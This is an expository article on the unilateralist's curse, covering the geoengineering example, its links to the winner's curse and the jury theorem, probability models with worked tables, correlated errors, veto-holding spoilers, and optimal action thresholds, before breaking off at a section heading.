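# The unilateralist's curse, and how independent actors with a shared aim duplicate or cancel each other's work

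## What the unilateralist's curse is

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to take harmful steps too often when any one member can take the step for everybody and each member relies on her own judgement. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) illustrates it with an example from geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the earth's climate. Suppose that each of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations can cool the planet by releasing sulfate aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight. Each nation decides separately. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, and the global average temperature drops by almost one degree.

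The lone nation may be right about the cooling, but the argument is about what happens over many decisions of this kind. Every nation's estimate contains some error. A harmful project goes ahead as soon as one nation overestimates its value by enough, and this becomes more likely as the number of nations grows. If each of the twenty nations independently has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one does so is about 64 per cent. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) adds that most cities could probably afford an aerosol programme too, and that with so many possible starters, somebody would almost certainly start one even if most of the world thought it a terrible idea. Errors do much less damage when the project is good, because if one nation is too cautious, another can still go ahead.

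An *initiative* is a step that any one actor can take and that affects everyone, no matter who takes it. The model assumes, for example, that the aerosols do the same good or harm whichever nation releases them. A *unilateralist situation* is one in which each member of a group can undertake or spoil an initiative regardless of what the others do. An actor follows the *naive rule* if she acts if and only if her own estimate of the initiative's value is positive. The *unilateralist's curse* is the tendency of a group in such a situation to undertake (or spoil) initiatives too often when each member acts on her own estimate.

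The curse also applies in the reverse of the geoengineering case, when one actor, a *spoiler*, can block something that needs everyone's participation. In Norse myth, the goddess Hel agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess does not, so he stays in the underworld. A single state can likewise block a treaty that takes effect only once all signatories have ratified it. In these cases the lowest estimate of the action's value decides the outcome, so the group does too little.

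The argument first circulated as a working paper of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) sets out the same model and geoengineering case that the journal *Social Epistemology* published in 2016. The name is slightly older, since the working paper cites a 2012 technical report, written by Armstrong for the institute, that has the curse in its title. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, has an entry on the curse, but its definition covers only harmful steps that somebody takes and leaves out spoilers.

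The curse requires neither selfishness nor optimism. In the geoengineering case, all twenty nations want to release the aerosols if and only if that serves the common good, and they differ only over whether it does. Even though estimates in the model are as likely to be too low as too high, the group still acts too often because whoever has the highest estimate decides. Optimism would make this worse, but it affects even an actor who decides alone, so Bostrom and colleagues treated it in 2013 as a separate problem. General pessimism can offset the curse until the group grows so large that someone's estimate is positive anyway.

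### The winner's curse and the jury theorem

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg adapted the idea from auction theory, where the *winner's curse* is the tendency of the winning bidder to pay more than the item is worth. Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described this tendency in 1971. According to *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, in the petroleum geologists' magazine AAPG Explorer, their task was to prevent a repeat of a sale in which the company won everything it bid on and then had strained budgets for a couple of years.

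Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, explains the mechanism with drilling rights that are worth the same to every company. The companies' experts are right on average, but their estimates vary widely because the amount of oil in the ground is hard to judge. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so companies tend to win the tracts they overvalue and lose the ones they undervalue.

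Max Bazerman and William Samuelson produced the winner's curse with business students at Boston University, in an experiment that Thaler recounts. They held 48 auctions of jars filled with coins or other small objects, each jar worth $8. The students underestimated the value on average, at $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, and the average winner lost $2.01. Group size also affected the results. In experiments by John Kagel and Dan Levin, bidders in groups of three to five typically made a profit, while groups of six or seven had an average loss of 88 cents per auction. The students bid more aggressively in the larger groups, when they should have been more cautious.

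The evidence from real lease sales is less clear. Thaler cites one study of 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico, issued between 1954 and 1969, which found an average loss of $192,128 per lease. A second analysis of the same sales used different assumptions about discount rates and oil prices and found that the companies made money. Even in that analysis, 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more by lowering all their bids.

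A bidder who understands the winner's curse bids below her own estimate. Robert Wilson, who shared the 2020 economics prize, worked out the best strategy for one common kind of auction, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020) explains. The unilateralist's curse has the same structure, since the highest estimate decides the outcome in both. But a bidder wants a purchase that is good for her, whereas an actor in a unilateralist situation wants an initiative that is good for all. Construction firms that regularly fell for the winner's curse would soon go bankrupt, as Thaler remarks, while a nation that mistakenly chooses to cool the planet spreads the loss over everyone and may never bear enough of it to change its habits.

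Bostrom and colleagues describe the curse as, in a sense, the obverse of the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of them correct. If every voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of one another, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. Bostrom and colleagues put it more loosely, saying that the average of a group's estimates tends to move closer to the true value as the group grows. The highest estimate, by contrast, tends to move further above the true value.

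If each of the twenty nations has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 64 per cent. The chance that a majority of eleven or more make it together is below one in a billion. The nations are equally prone to error in both cases, so the difference in risk comes only from whether one nation can act alone or a majority must agree.

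Both figures rest on the assumption that the nations err independently, which real groups seldom do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that people who share evidence, concepts and methods tend to make the same mistakes, even if they never talk to one another. If all twenty nations relied on one faulty climate model, a majority for a harmful project would not be surprising. Such *correlated errors*, mistakes that actors share because they rely on the same evidence, training or advisers, limit how much any vote can help.

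### Why it is neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a race

The unilateralist's curse is easily mistaken for a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) gives the example of overfishing, a similar problem with many players, in which every fisher gains by catching as much as possible, though none wants the fish to run out.

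One way to tell the problems apart is to imagine that everybody learns the truth about what is at stake. The fishers would go on overfishing, since each still profits from catching more while the damage falls on them all. The twenty nations would stop disagreeing, and if the aerosols are harmful, the lone nation would drop its plan, because it only wanted to act for the common good. So the fishers need something that changes what each of them gains, such as quotas or fines, and the nations need a better way of pooling or discounting their judgements.

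Actual cases often mix the two problems. Bostrom and colleagues point out that self-interested actors may do harm because their interest diverges from the common good, or because they overestimate how much an action benefits them. The same institutions can help with both problems. Armstrong regards pollution as more a question of coordination than of unilateralism, but he notes that the slow international negotiations it calls for would also lead governments to share information and estimates, which is what countering the curse requires.

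Races are harder to separate from the unilateralist's curse, because the people in them often claim to act for everyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a contest between two players to deploy artificial general intelligence, an AI able to perform all human cognitive tasks. Whoever deploys first takes nearly the whole prize if the system is safe, but both players suffer the same catastrophe if it is unsafe. The expected catastrophe is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels out when she compares the two, and a larger catastrophe deters neither player. If each player also believes her own safety work is better than her rival's, the prospect of catastrophe gives her a reason to hurry. This extra incentive equals the loss from the catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the chance she gives herself of deploying safely and the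 chance she gives her rival.

Tan writes that the resulting equation "formalizes" the unilateralist's curse, but it seems to describe a different problem. The players in the model compete for a prize that only one can win. They race even in the basic version, where both have the same chance of deploying safely and neither is mistaken about it, so full information would not stop them. The added belief also makes the value of deployment depend on who deploys, which the definition of an initiative rules out. Like the curse, the race does involve an actor who trusts her own judgement over everybody else's. Tan's remedies, liability for unsafe deployment and a division of the prize, change what the players stand to gain, so they would have little effect on actors who already want only the common good.

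### Three ways to harm a shared cause

Actors with the same aim can also waste effort even when none of them takes a step that harms everyone. Suppose the twenty nations postpone any release to study aerosols first, and five of them, unaware of one another, fund the same laboratory study of how sulfate particles affect rainfall. This is *duplicated work*, meaning effort spent on what another actor is already doing, beyond what is worthwhile as a check or a second attempt. A second study may well reveal a mistake in the first, but a fifth identical one probably adds little. The duplication doesn't harm the climate, but it takes up time the researchers could have spent finding out something else.

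Suppose one nation releases aerosols to cool the climate, and another, convinced that the cooling is a mistake, releases a warming gas to offset it. Both want a climate that people can live with, and both pay for their programmes, but the temperature ends up roughly where it started. This is *counteracting work*, efforts by actors with the same final aim that reduce each other's effect. The curse can lead to it. Bostrom and colleagues observe that the curse persists in a milder form when somebody can reverse the initiative, because reversal uses up resources and the harm may come before anyone notices it. They mention a costly tug-of-war between disagreeing actors as one possible result.

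The curse requires only one active party. If one nation releases aerosols, the planet cools even if the other nineteen do nothing. Duplication and counteraction each require at least two active parties, but they have different causes. The five nations with the rainfall study may all have judged its value correctly. They didn't know that another nation was already doing it, and a public list of current projects would have saved them the expense of duplicating it. The list would not prevent the curse, because a nation that overrates the aerosols would see that nobody had released any yet and might conclude that it should. The nations that cool and warm against each other probably don't need a list. Each can see what the other is doing and thinks it a mistake, and news of the other's next release may only lead it to add more of its own.

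## How independent errors add up to too much action

In the geoengineering case, each of the twenty nations was assumed to have a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, this chance depends on how much harm the project would do and how far the actors' estimates tend to stray from the truth.

Suppose N actors consider the same initiative. Its true value V*, which none of them knows, may be positive or negative. Each actor estimates it as V* + d, where d is her error. The errors are independent and come from the same probability distribution, and F(x) is the probability that an error is at most x. Every actor follows the naive rule.

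Suppose the initiative is harmful, so that V* is negative. An actor takes it for a good one only if her error is large enough to lift her estimate above zero, which means that d must be greater than −V*. The probability of this is

p = 1 − F(−V*).

She refrains with probability F(−V*). Since the errors are independent, the probability that all N actors refrain is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. The probability that at least one of them acts is therefore

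P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V*)^N.

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with errors that follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About two-thirds of errors lie between −1 and 1. If V* = −1, an actor launches the initiative only when she overestimates its value by more than one standard deviation. F(1) is about 0.841, so a single actor does this 15.9 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one actor launches it is 49.9 per cent with four actors, 57.8 per cent with five and 96.8 per cent with twenty. The 2016 paper gives four as the number of actors at which the probability passes 50 per cent, but its own formula gives five, a difference too small to affect the argument.

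The same formula gives the chance that somebody acts for other degrees of harm:

| True value V* | 1 actor | 4 actors | 5 actors | 20 actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 30.9% | 77.1% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| −1 | 15.9% | 49.9% | 57.8% | 96.8% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 8.8% | 10.9% | 36.9% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 2.7% |

An initiative with V* = −2 needs 31 actors before the chance that somebody launches it passes 50 per cent, and one with V* = −3 needs more than 500. The curse can still apply to the worst disasters, because the table gives V* in units of the typical size of an error. Doubling both the harm and the errors therefore leaves every probability unchanged. A catastrophic project can belong in the row for −1 if its effects are hard enough to predict, as they may well be for an untried way of cooling the planet.

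As the number of actors grows, P approaches 1 however bad the initiative is, with one exception that Bostrom and colleagues noted in 2013. If errors have an upper limit and the initiative's net harm exceeds that limit, no actor can mistake it for beneficial, so P stays at zero for any N.

The argument so far assumes that actors follow the naive rule. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that informal accounts of the curse often fail to mention that such actors are irrational, since a rational actor would allow for what the others might know. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments, with 1,518 participants, on how people actually behave. Some were games with laypeople, and others presented scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges. People often acted when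 their own information made acting look only slightly better than refraining, and on the whole they acted too often. Reluctance to bear sole responsibility for a bad outcome made them less likely to act, but usually not by enough to offset this tendency. So the naive rule exaggerates how readily people act, though probably not by enough to make the model irrelevant.

### Why good initiatives lose almost nothing

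A good initiative goes undone only if every actor underestimates its value enough to refrain. With V* = +1, a lone actor wrongly refrains 15.9 per cent of the time, while the members of a group of five all refrain only about once in 10,000 cases.

Actors who follow the naive rule therefore get an expected value of V* × (1 − F(−V*)^N). When V* is positive, this is close to V*. Even at V* = +0.1, where an initiative is barely worth having, five actors all pass it up only 2 per cent of the time, and they lose little when they do. When V* = −1, the expected loss grows from 0.16 with one actor to 0.58 with five.

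Suppose half of all proposals are worth +1 and half are worth −1. Someone who could always tell which were which would gain 0.5 per proposal on average. One fallible actor gains 0.34, a group of five gains 0.21, and a group of twenty gains less than 0.02. Larger groups contain more people who correctly judge a proposal to be harmful, but those people can't stop someone else from carrying it out.

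The comparison changes if harmful proposals are rare. Moving from one actor to five nearly eliminates the 15.9 per cent chance of missing a good proposal but adds 42 percentage points to the chance of launching a bad one. If good proposals are worth +1 and bad ones −1, five people who can each act alone do better than one when fewer than about 27 per cent of proposals are bad.

### Ten organisations that are right nine times in ten

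*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* gives a simpler version of the calculation, without a bell curve. In its hypothetical example, ten organisations want to prevent the mistreatment of digital minds, meaning AI systems whose mental states might matter morally. Each must decide whether to make the subject an issue in national politics now or wait until the science is further along. Waiting is better, and each organisation has a 90 per cent chance of seeing this.

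The chance that all ten wait is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. In the other 65 per cent of cases, at least one goes ahead and the subject enters politics too early. The most likely outcome, at 39 per cent, is that exactly one organisation gets it wrong. An observer might then blame that organisation for poor judgement, although it was as reliable as the rest.

The essay proposes red teaming, a deliberate search for flaws in one's own plan, and supposes that it cuts each organisation's error rate from 10 per cent to 3 per cent, with internal reviewers accounting for three points of the improvement and outside reviewers for four. The chance that all ten organisations wait is then 0.97^10, or about 74 per cent. These error rates are invented, but the same arithmetic shows that each organisation would have to be right about 99.5 per cent of the time to raise that chance to 95 per cent. If the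 group grew to twenty organisations, each right 97 per cent of the time, the chance that all of them wait would fall to 54 per cent.

### Errors that actors share

The ten organisations in the example make their mistakes independently, but real ones would have correlated errors. Li and Hai (2026) model this in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* by dividing each committee member's error into a part that all members share and a part unique to that member. The correlation ρ (rho), between 0 and 1, is the shared part's fraction of the error's total variance. One of the rules they examine accepts a proposal as soon as any one member approves it, which is how a unilateralist situation works. They prove that under this rule a higher correlation always makes acceptance less likely, whether the proposal is good or bad.

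With V* = −1, raising the correlation between actors' errors from ρ = 0 to ρ = 0.5 lowers the chance that at least one of five actors launches the initiative from 57.8 to 41.4 per cent. For twenty actors, the chance falls from 96.8 to 65.4 per cent, about the same as for six independent actors. If ρ = 1, everyone makes the same error, and the chance is 15.9 per cent for a group of any size. Correlated errors therefore weaken the curse, but for any correlation below 1 the chance still climbs towards certainty as the group grows.

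Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, measure a set of dependent sources by the smaller number of independent sources that would carry as much information. That number depends on how the sources are used. The twenty actors with ρ = 0.5 are as rash as six independent actors, but if they averaged their estimates, the average would be only about as accurate as that of two independent actors.

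Correlated errors do harm when all the actors make the same mistake. Five actors with independent errors all overlook an initiative worth +1 in about 0.01 per cent of cases, because at least one of them nearly always sees its value. If their errors are correlated at ρ = 0.5, all five overlook it in 1.5 per cent of cases, because they are more likely to be too cautious at the same time.

Li and Hai also measured how strongly language models' errors correlate. They had 28 models make judgments such as whether evidence supported a claim or whether a program was correct. Among models with openly available parameters, the average correlation between models from different families was about 0.58 on items the models should have approved and 0.60 on items they should have rejected. Repeated runs of a single model had a median correlation of 1.00. Twenty copies of one model would therefore behave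 like little more than one actor, while twenty different models might still behave like several. The figures come from four sets of short test questions with known answers, so they are only a rough guide to harder decisions, and they don't measure how closely the errors of governments or charities agree.

### Careless actors and bold actors

So far every actor has been equally accurate and equally willing to act. Kretschmer and Jaspersen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Mediocrity*, write the probability that an evaluator approves a project as 1 − F(R − x, σ), where x is the project's true value, σ is the standard deviation of the evaluator's errors, and R is her *threshold*, the estimated value above which she approves. The naive rule sets R at zero. Letting σ and R vary between actors shows how a single unusual member affects a group.

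Suppose five actors can each launch an initiative with V* = −2. If σ = 1 for all of them, each has a 2.3 per cent chance of launching it, and the chance that at least one does is 10.9 per cent. If one actor is more careless, with σ = 2, her own chance rises to 15.9 per cent, which is higher than the chance that any of the other four launches it. The chance that at least one of the five does then rises to 23.3 per cent.

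A difference in appetite for risk can have the same effect. Suppose all five actors are equally accurate, with σ = 1, and V* = −1. Four are cautious and act only if their estimate exceeds 1, while the fifth acts on any estimate above zero. The cautious actors again have a 2.3 per cent chance each of acting and the bold one 15.9 per cent, so the group's chance is again 23.3 per cent. Nobody could tell from the outcome alone whether the cause was carelessness or boldness.

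A group in which anyone can act is no more reliable than its least reliable member. Suppose nine of the ten organisations are 97 per cent accurate and one is only 70 per cent accurate. The chance that all ten wait is then 53 per cent, down from 74 per cent when all ten are 97 per cent accurate. Even if the other nine never made a mistake, it would be only 70 per cent. For a given average accuracy, the group does best when its members are equally accurate, so improving the weakest member's accuracy helps more than improving the strongest member's by the same number of points.

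### Undoing a step and trying again

If somebody can reverse the initiative, the probability that it starts stays the same but the expected loss shrinks. Suppose five actors face an initiative with V* = −1 and can stop it after it has done a tenth of its harm. The chance of a launch is still 57.8 per cent, but the expected loss drops from 0.58 to about 0.06, plus any loss from stopping it. The actors may become less careful if they know they can stop it, which would offset part of the benefit.

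If any of the five can undo the initiative on her own judgement, good initiatives are no longer safe. For V* = +1, the chance that at least one of the five thinks the initiative harmful, and so undoes it, is again 57.8 per cent. Reversibility helps most when a trial shows everybody the true value, because the decision to stop then no longer rests on the same uncertain estimates as the decision to start.

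Repeated decisions raise the risk further, because nations can usually reconsider a refusal but may be unable to reverse a launch. Those that decide against releasing aerosols this year can consider it again after their next elections. If each of the twenty nations considers a harmful programme three times, with an independent 5 per cent chance of error each time, there are sixty chances of error instead of twenty, and the probability that at least one nation goes ahead rises from 64 to 95 per cent.

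That is an upper estimate. A government that reconsiders with the same advisers and climate model will mostly repeat its earlier judgement, so its three decisions count as fewer than three independent ones. Better evidence may also reduce the errors between decisions. A new government with new advisers will judge more independently, and there may be many new governments over several decades.

On average, a single decision-maker would launch between one and two out of ten separate harmful proposals with V* = −1, while five actors who can each act alone would launch nearly six.

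### Steps that need more than one actor

Many steps take more than one willing actor. In an example from the essay on digital minds, no single advocate can start a movement for AI rights, but any two can. Most advocates see that it is too early, but two disagree and start the movement anyway. If ten organisations are each right 90 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one is wrong is 65 per cent, and the chance that at least two are wrong is 26 per cent. Needing a partner makes mistaken action much less likely, but a mistaken minority can still act against the judgement of the rest.

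Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, give the general formula. They study organisations whose members share the same objectives and differ only in their judgement of projects. If each of N members approves a project with probability p, the probability that at least k of them approve it is the sum, over every number j from k up to N, of

C(N, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(N − j),

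where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of N. Setting k = 1 gives back the formula for the curse. For five actors with standard normal errors, the results are as follows:

| Actors needed (k) | Harmful initiative (V* = −1) goes ahead | Good initiative (V* = +1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.8% | 99.99% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 81.9% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 42.2% |

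Requiring two actors instead of one removes more than two-thirds of the risk and adds almost no missed opportunities. When all five must take part, the good initiative fails more often than not. The best number to require depends on the mix of proposals and on the errors people make. Sah and Stiglitz show that if nearly every project is good, any scrutiny does more harm than it prevents, and that a poor stock of projects calls for a larger k.

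A fixed k gives less protection as the group grows. With twenty potential participants, the harmful initiative goes ahead 85 per cent of the time if two actors suffice, and 64 per cent of the time if three do. The best k is therefore larger in a larger group, although Sah and Stiglitz find that it rises more slowly than group size. Nobody can choose k when it reflects what a project physically requires. A technique that once took three laboratories may later take one, and the risk then rises even if nobody has become less careful.

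The table assumes that the actors judge independently and that those who favour the step find each other. Looking for a partner tends to undermine this independence, since an enthusiast will try to persuade the people she approaches. With a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the chance that all five approve the harmful initiative is 1.5 per cent instead of 0.01 per cent. Li and Hai prove that as the correlation approaches 1, the choice of k stops mattering, because the group behaves like one person under any rule.

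### Spoilers and the Security Council

When an action needs everyone to take part, any one actor can block it. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), a paper on how organisations select projects, compares two rules for a pair of evaluators: one approval is enough, or both must approve. If each evaluator independently approves a project with probability p, it passes with probability p(2 − p) under the first rule and p^2 under the second. The first rule accepts more bad projects, and the second rejects more good ones.

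For a group of any size, the spoiler case is the original formula with the sign reversed. Take an initiative with a positive V*. An actor wrongly judges it harmful if her error is below −V*, which has probability F(−V*). The chance that at least one of N actors blocks it is

1 − (1 − F(−V*))^N.

If five actors must all agree before an initiative goes ahead, and their errors are independent and standard normal, they block an initiative with a true value (V*) of +1 in 57.8 per cent of cases. This is the same as the chance that at least one of five actors launches an initiative with V* = −1 when each can act alone. When all five must agree, that harmful initiative goes ahead only if every actor overrates it enough to judge it beneficial, which happens about once in 10,000 cases.

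Bostrom and colleagues take the United Nations Security Council as their main real-world example. Its five permanent members, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, can each veto any non-procedural resolution. In the Council's early years, the Soviet Union often used the veto to keep new members out of the United Nations. The United States has since blocked resolutions criticising Israel, and Russia and China have blocked resolutions on the Syrian conflict. When the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements in 2011, it appealed to the common good, arguing that the resolution would hinder peace talks.

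On the model's assumptions, five members who all sincerely wanted the best for the world would still block most resolutions with a value of +1, so a veto does not prove bad faith. But independent errors would spread vetoes fairly evenly across members and subjects, whereas in these examples the same state repeatedly blocks the same kind of resolution. That pattern looks more like a lasting difference of interests or values than random error, and Bostrom and colleagues accept that some vetoes presumably reflect national interests. The Council is a clear example of how much power a spoiler has, but much weaker evidence of how often honest misjudgement leads to a veto.

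### What the model leaves out

Acting is free in the model. If each actor has to pay for the initiative herself and weighs that cost, the cost works like a higher threshold for acting. With a cost of 1, the chance that at least one of five actors launches an initiative with V* = −1 falls from 57.8 to 10.9 per cent. The chance that nobody launches a good one with V* = +1 rises from almost nothing to 3.1 per cent, and could rise much further if each actor hopes that another will pay. The claim that good initiatives almost always get launched therefore depends on actors having no reason to leave the work to somebody else.

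Self-interest, by contrast, makes action more likely when an actor stands to gain from the step. Suppose each of the five would gain 0.5 privately and adds it to her estimate. For V* = −1, the chance that at least one of them acts rises from 57.8 to 84.2 per cent. As with overfishing, better information alone would not remove the problem.

In the model, the initiative also has the same value whoever carries it out. According to the essay on digital minds, this is doubtful in practice, since organisations that often misjudge whether to act will probably also make more mistakes in carrying out the plan. An organisation that starts a political campaign too early may well run it badly too. If so, the harm is greater than V* reflects, because the actor most likely to go ahead alone is also one of the least able to carry out the initiative well.

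## What actors do if they reason about one another

In the calculations so far, each actor relies on her own estimate without asking why nobody else has acted. An actor who does ask has a reason to be more cautious, even if she has heard nothing from the others.

Suppose one of the twenty nations believes that releasing the aerosols would do good. If another nation is going to release them anyway, the first nation's choice makes no difference, because the planet cools either way. Its choice matters only if the other nineteen all hold back. The nation is then *decisive*, meaning that its choice settles the outcome. It should therefore estimate the value of release assuming that it is decisive. If the others would hold back only because they judge the aerosols harmful, this means assuming that nineteen nations disagree with it, and its own estimate is probably too high.

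Bostrom and colleagues take this reasoning from auction theory, where economists call it *bid shading*. A bidder pays only if she wins, so she should care only about what the item is worth in the cases where she wins. A student who values a jar of coins at $10 should ask what it is worth if everyone else in the room values it at less. As Bostrom and colleagues describe it, a rational bidder offers less than she expected the item to be worth before the auction, and exactly what she would expect after learning that she had won. (A bidder who also wants a profit would go lower still.)

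A spoiler, meaning an actor that can block a joint action alone, should assume that no one else would block it. For example, a permanent member of the UN Security Council considering a veto should assume that the other four would let the resolution through, because otherwise its veto makes no difference. It then has to explain why it alone sees harm in the resolution.

*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* recommends the same reasoning to advocates and adds two points. First, if actors differ in reliability, an organisation that finds itself acting alone has some evidence that it is one of the less reliable ones, and so may carry out the plan badly. Second, an organisation that launches a campaign years before any other would have has probably launched it too early, though there is less cause for doubt if the launch is close to the date others would choose.

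### The best common threshold

Bostrom and colleagues work out how much caution this calls for in one simple case. The true value V* now varies from one proposal to the next and follows a standard normal distribution, so good and bad proposals are equally common. Each of N actors sees V* plus an independent error, also standard normal, and acts if and only if this estimate exceeds a threshold T that all the actors share. They then look for the T that gives the group the highest expected value.

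Raising T slightly changes the outcome only when one actor's estimate lies right at T and everyone else's lies below it. The initiative would have gone ahead and now does not. This is an improvement as long as such initiatives are worth less than nothing on average, so the best T is the one that satisfies

E[V* | own estimate = T, all other estimates < T] = 0.

Written out, with φ for the height of the standard normal curve and Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal error is below x, the condition is

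∫ V φ(V) φ(T − V) Φ(T − V)^(N − 1) dV = 0.

The three factors after V give the frequency of initiatives worth V, the likelihood that such an initiative produces an estimate equal to T, and the probability that the other N − 1 estimates all fall below T.

The 2013 working paper by Bostrom and colleagues also gives a formula for the initiative's value given only that one's own estimate is the highest. When the errors are independent and come from the same distribution, that fact alone carries no information about the value, because each actor has a one-in-N chance of holding the highest estimate whether the initiative is good or bad. It is evidence against the initiative only when combined with the size of the estimate, as in the condition above.

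For two actors, Bostrom and colleagues give a best threshold of 0.54, which is possible to check by hand. Suppose an actor's estimate is exactly 0.54. Values and errors vary equally widely, so on average half of any estimate is error, and her best guess at V* is 0.27. The variance of V* around that guess is 0.5. Now suppose that the other actor's estimate is below 0.54. From the first actor's point of view, the other estimate has mean 0.27 and variance 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so 0.54 lies 0.27/√1.5 = 0.22 standard deviations above its mean. The supposition lowers her expectation of V* by

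(0.5/√1.5) × φ(0.22)/Φ(0.22) = 0.408 × 0.389/0.587 = 0.27.

Her expectation is then 0.27 − 0.27 = 0, as it should be at the threshold.

For four actors the paper gives a threshold of 1. The same condition yields thresholds for groups of other sizes, and the formula from the previous section then gives the errors that remain:

| Actors | Best threshold T | Harmful initiative (V* = −1) goes ahead | Same, under the naive rule | Good initiative (V* = +1) missed at T |
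|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 12.0% | 29.2% | 10.4% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 8.8% | 49.9% | 6.2% |
| 5 | 1.13 | 8.0% | 57.8% | 5.1% |
| 20 | 1.84 | 4.4% | 96.8% | 1.1% |

Each additional actor makes the group more likely to carry out a bad initiative under the naive rule, but less likely to do so with the best threshold. With the best threshold, a larger group also misses fewer good initiatives. This threshold is high, so only an actor with an unusually favourable estimate acts. Among twenty actors, at least one will probably have such an estimate if the initiative is good, but probably none will if it is bad.

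An individual actor has to accept a good deal of frustration, because it must sometimes refrain when its own evidence favors acting. If one of twenty nations has an estimate of 1.5, its best guess from its own evidence is 0.75. That would be ample reason to act if it were alone, but it should still refrain.

The thresholds also hold only if everyone uses them. If one of two actors follows the naive rule and does not act, her estimate must have been below zero, which is stronger evidence against the initiative than an estimate below 0.54. The other actor's threshold should then rise to about 0.84. This extra caution achieves little, because the naive actor still launches 15.9 per cent of initiatives with V* = −1 on her own.

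A lone actor's threshold of zero follows from the assumption that good and bad proposals are equally common. If proposals were worth −1 on average, with the same spread, even a lone actor should act only if her estimate exceeded 1.

### Fifteen scientists and an unpublished paper

The best threshold is a rule for the whole group. Game theory starts from the individual and looks for an *equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only her own. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* applies Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's 1998 analysis of juries to the curse. When a conviction must be unanimous, one juror can cause an acquittal, just as one actor can launch an initiative. A juror who leans towards acquittal should notice that her vote matters only if all the others vote to convict, and that they may have good reasons.

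The essay uses a case from Bostrom and colleagues. Scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a variant of the virus that spreads through the air. A paper about it could help people develop defences or build a weapon, and any one of the scientists can publish it. In the essay's model, publication is equally likely to be good or bad. Each scientist receives a private signal, her own impression of which it is, and each signal is right with probability p, independently of the others. They all care only about making the correct decision.

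Suppose fifteen scientists have signals that are right 75 per cent of the time, and a mistaken publication is exactly as bad as a missed good one. Each scientist then wants the paper published if it is more likely to be good than bad, so her *bar*, the probability of a good outcome that she requires, is 50 per cent.

Suppose they all follow the naive rule and publish whenever their own signal is favourable. A scientist with a favourable signal is decisive only if the other fourteen have unfavourable ones. Her signal cancels one of theirs, which leaves thirteen against publication. Each of those divides the odds by three, so the odds that the paper is good are 1 to 3^13, or about one in 1.6 million. In general, the probability that publication is good for a decisive scientist with a favourable signal is

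1/(1 + (p/(1 − p))^(n − 2)),

where n is the number of scientists. This is below one half for any group of three or more. She would do better to stay silent, so the naive rule is not an equilibrium. She can work this out without speaking to anyone.

But if every scientist reasons this way, they all stay silent whatever their signals, so no one can learn anything about the others' views from their silence. A decisive scientist then has only her own favourable signal to go on. Given that signal, the paper is 75 per cent likely to be good, so she should publish. Once they all see this, they return to the naive rule, and the reasoning starts again.

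The essay breaks the circle with a *mixed strategy*, in which actors leave part of the decision to chance. Scientists with an unfavourable signal never publish, and those with a favourable one publish with probability g. The larger g is, the more silence counts as evidence against the paper. At the right value of g, a decisive scientist with a favourable signal finds good and bad equally likely, so she has no reason to prefer publishing or staying silent. If the paper is good, any other scientist stays silent with probability 1 − pg, and if it is bad, with probability 1 − (1 − p)g. The condition is therefore

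p(1 − pg)^(n − 1) = (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)g)^(n − 1).

With n = 15 and p = 0.75, this gives g = 0.145, which matches the essay's figure of about 15 per cent. Most scientists who think the paper should be published take no action.

The chance that a harmful paper appears is 1 − 0.75^15, or about 99%, under the naive rule and 1 − (1 − 0.25 × 0.145)^15, or about 43%, in the equilibrium. The essay also considers a majority vote, which fails only if at least eight of the fifteen signals are wrong.

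| How the scientists decide | Harmful paper published | Good paper missed | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All follow the naive rule | 98.7% | almost never | 49.3% |
| Mixed-strategy equilibrium | 42.6% | 17.7% | 30.2% |
| One scientist decides for all | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

### Whether rational actors escape the curse
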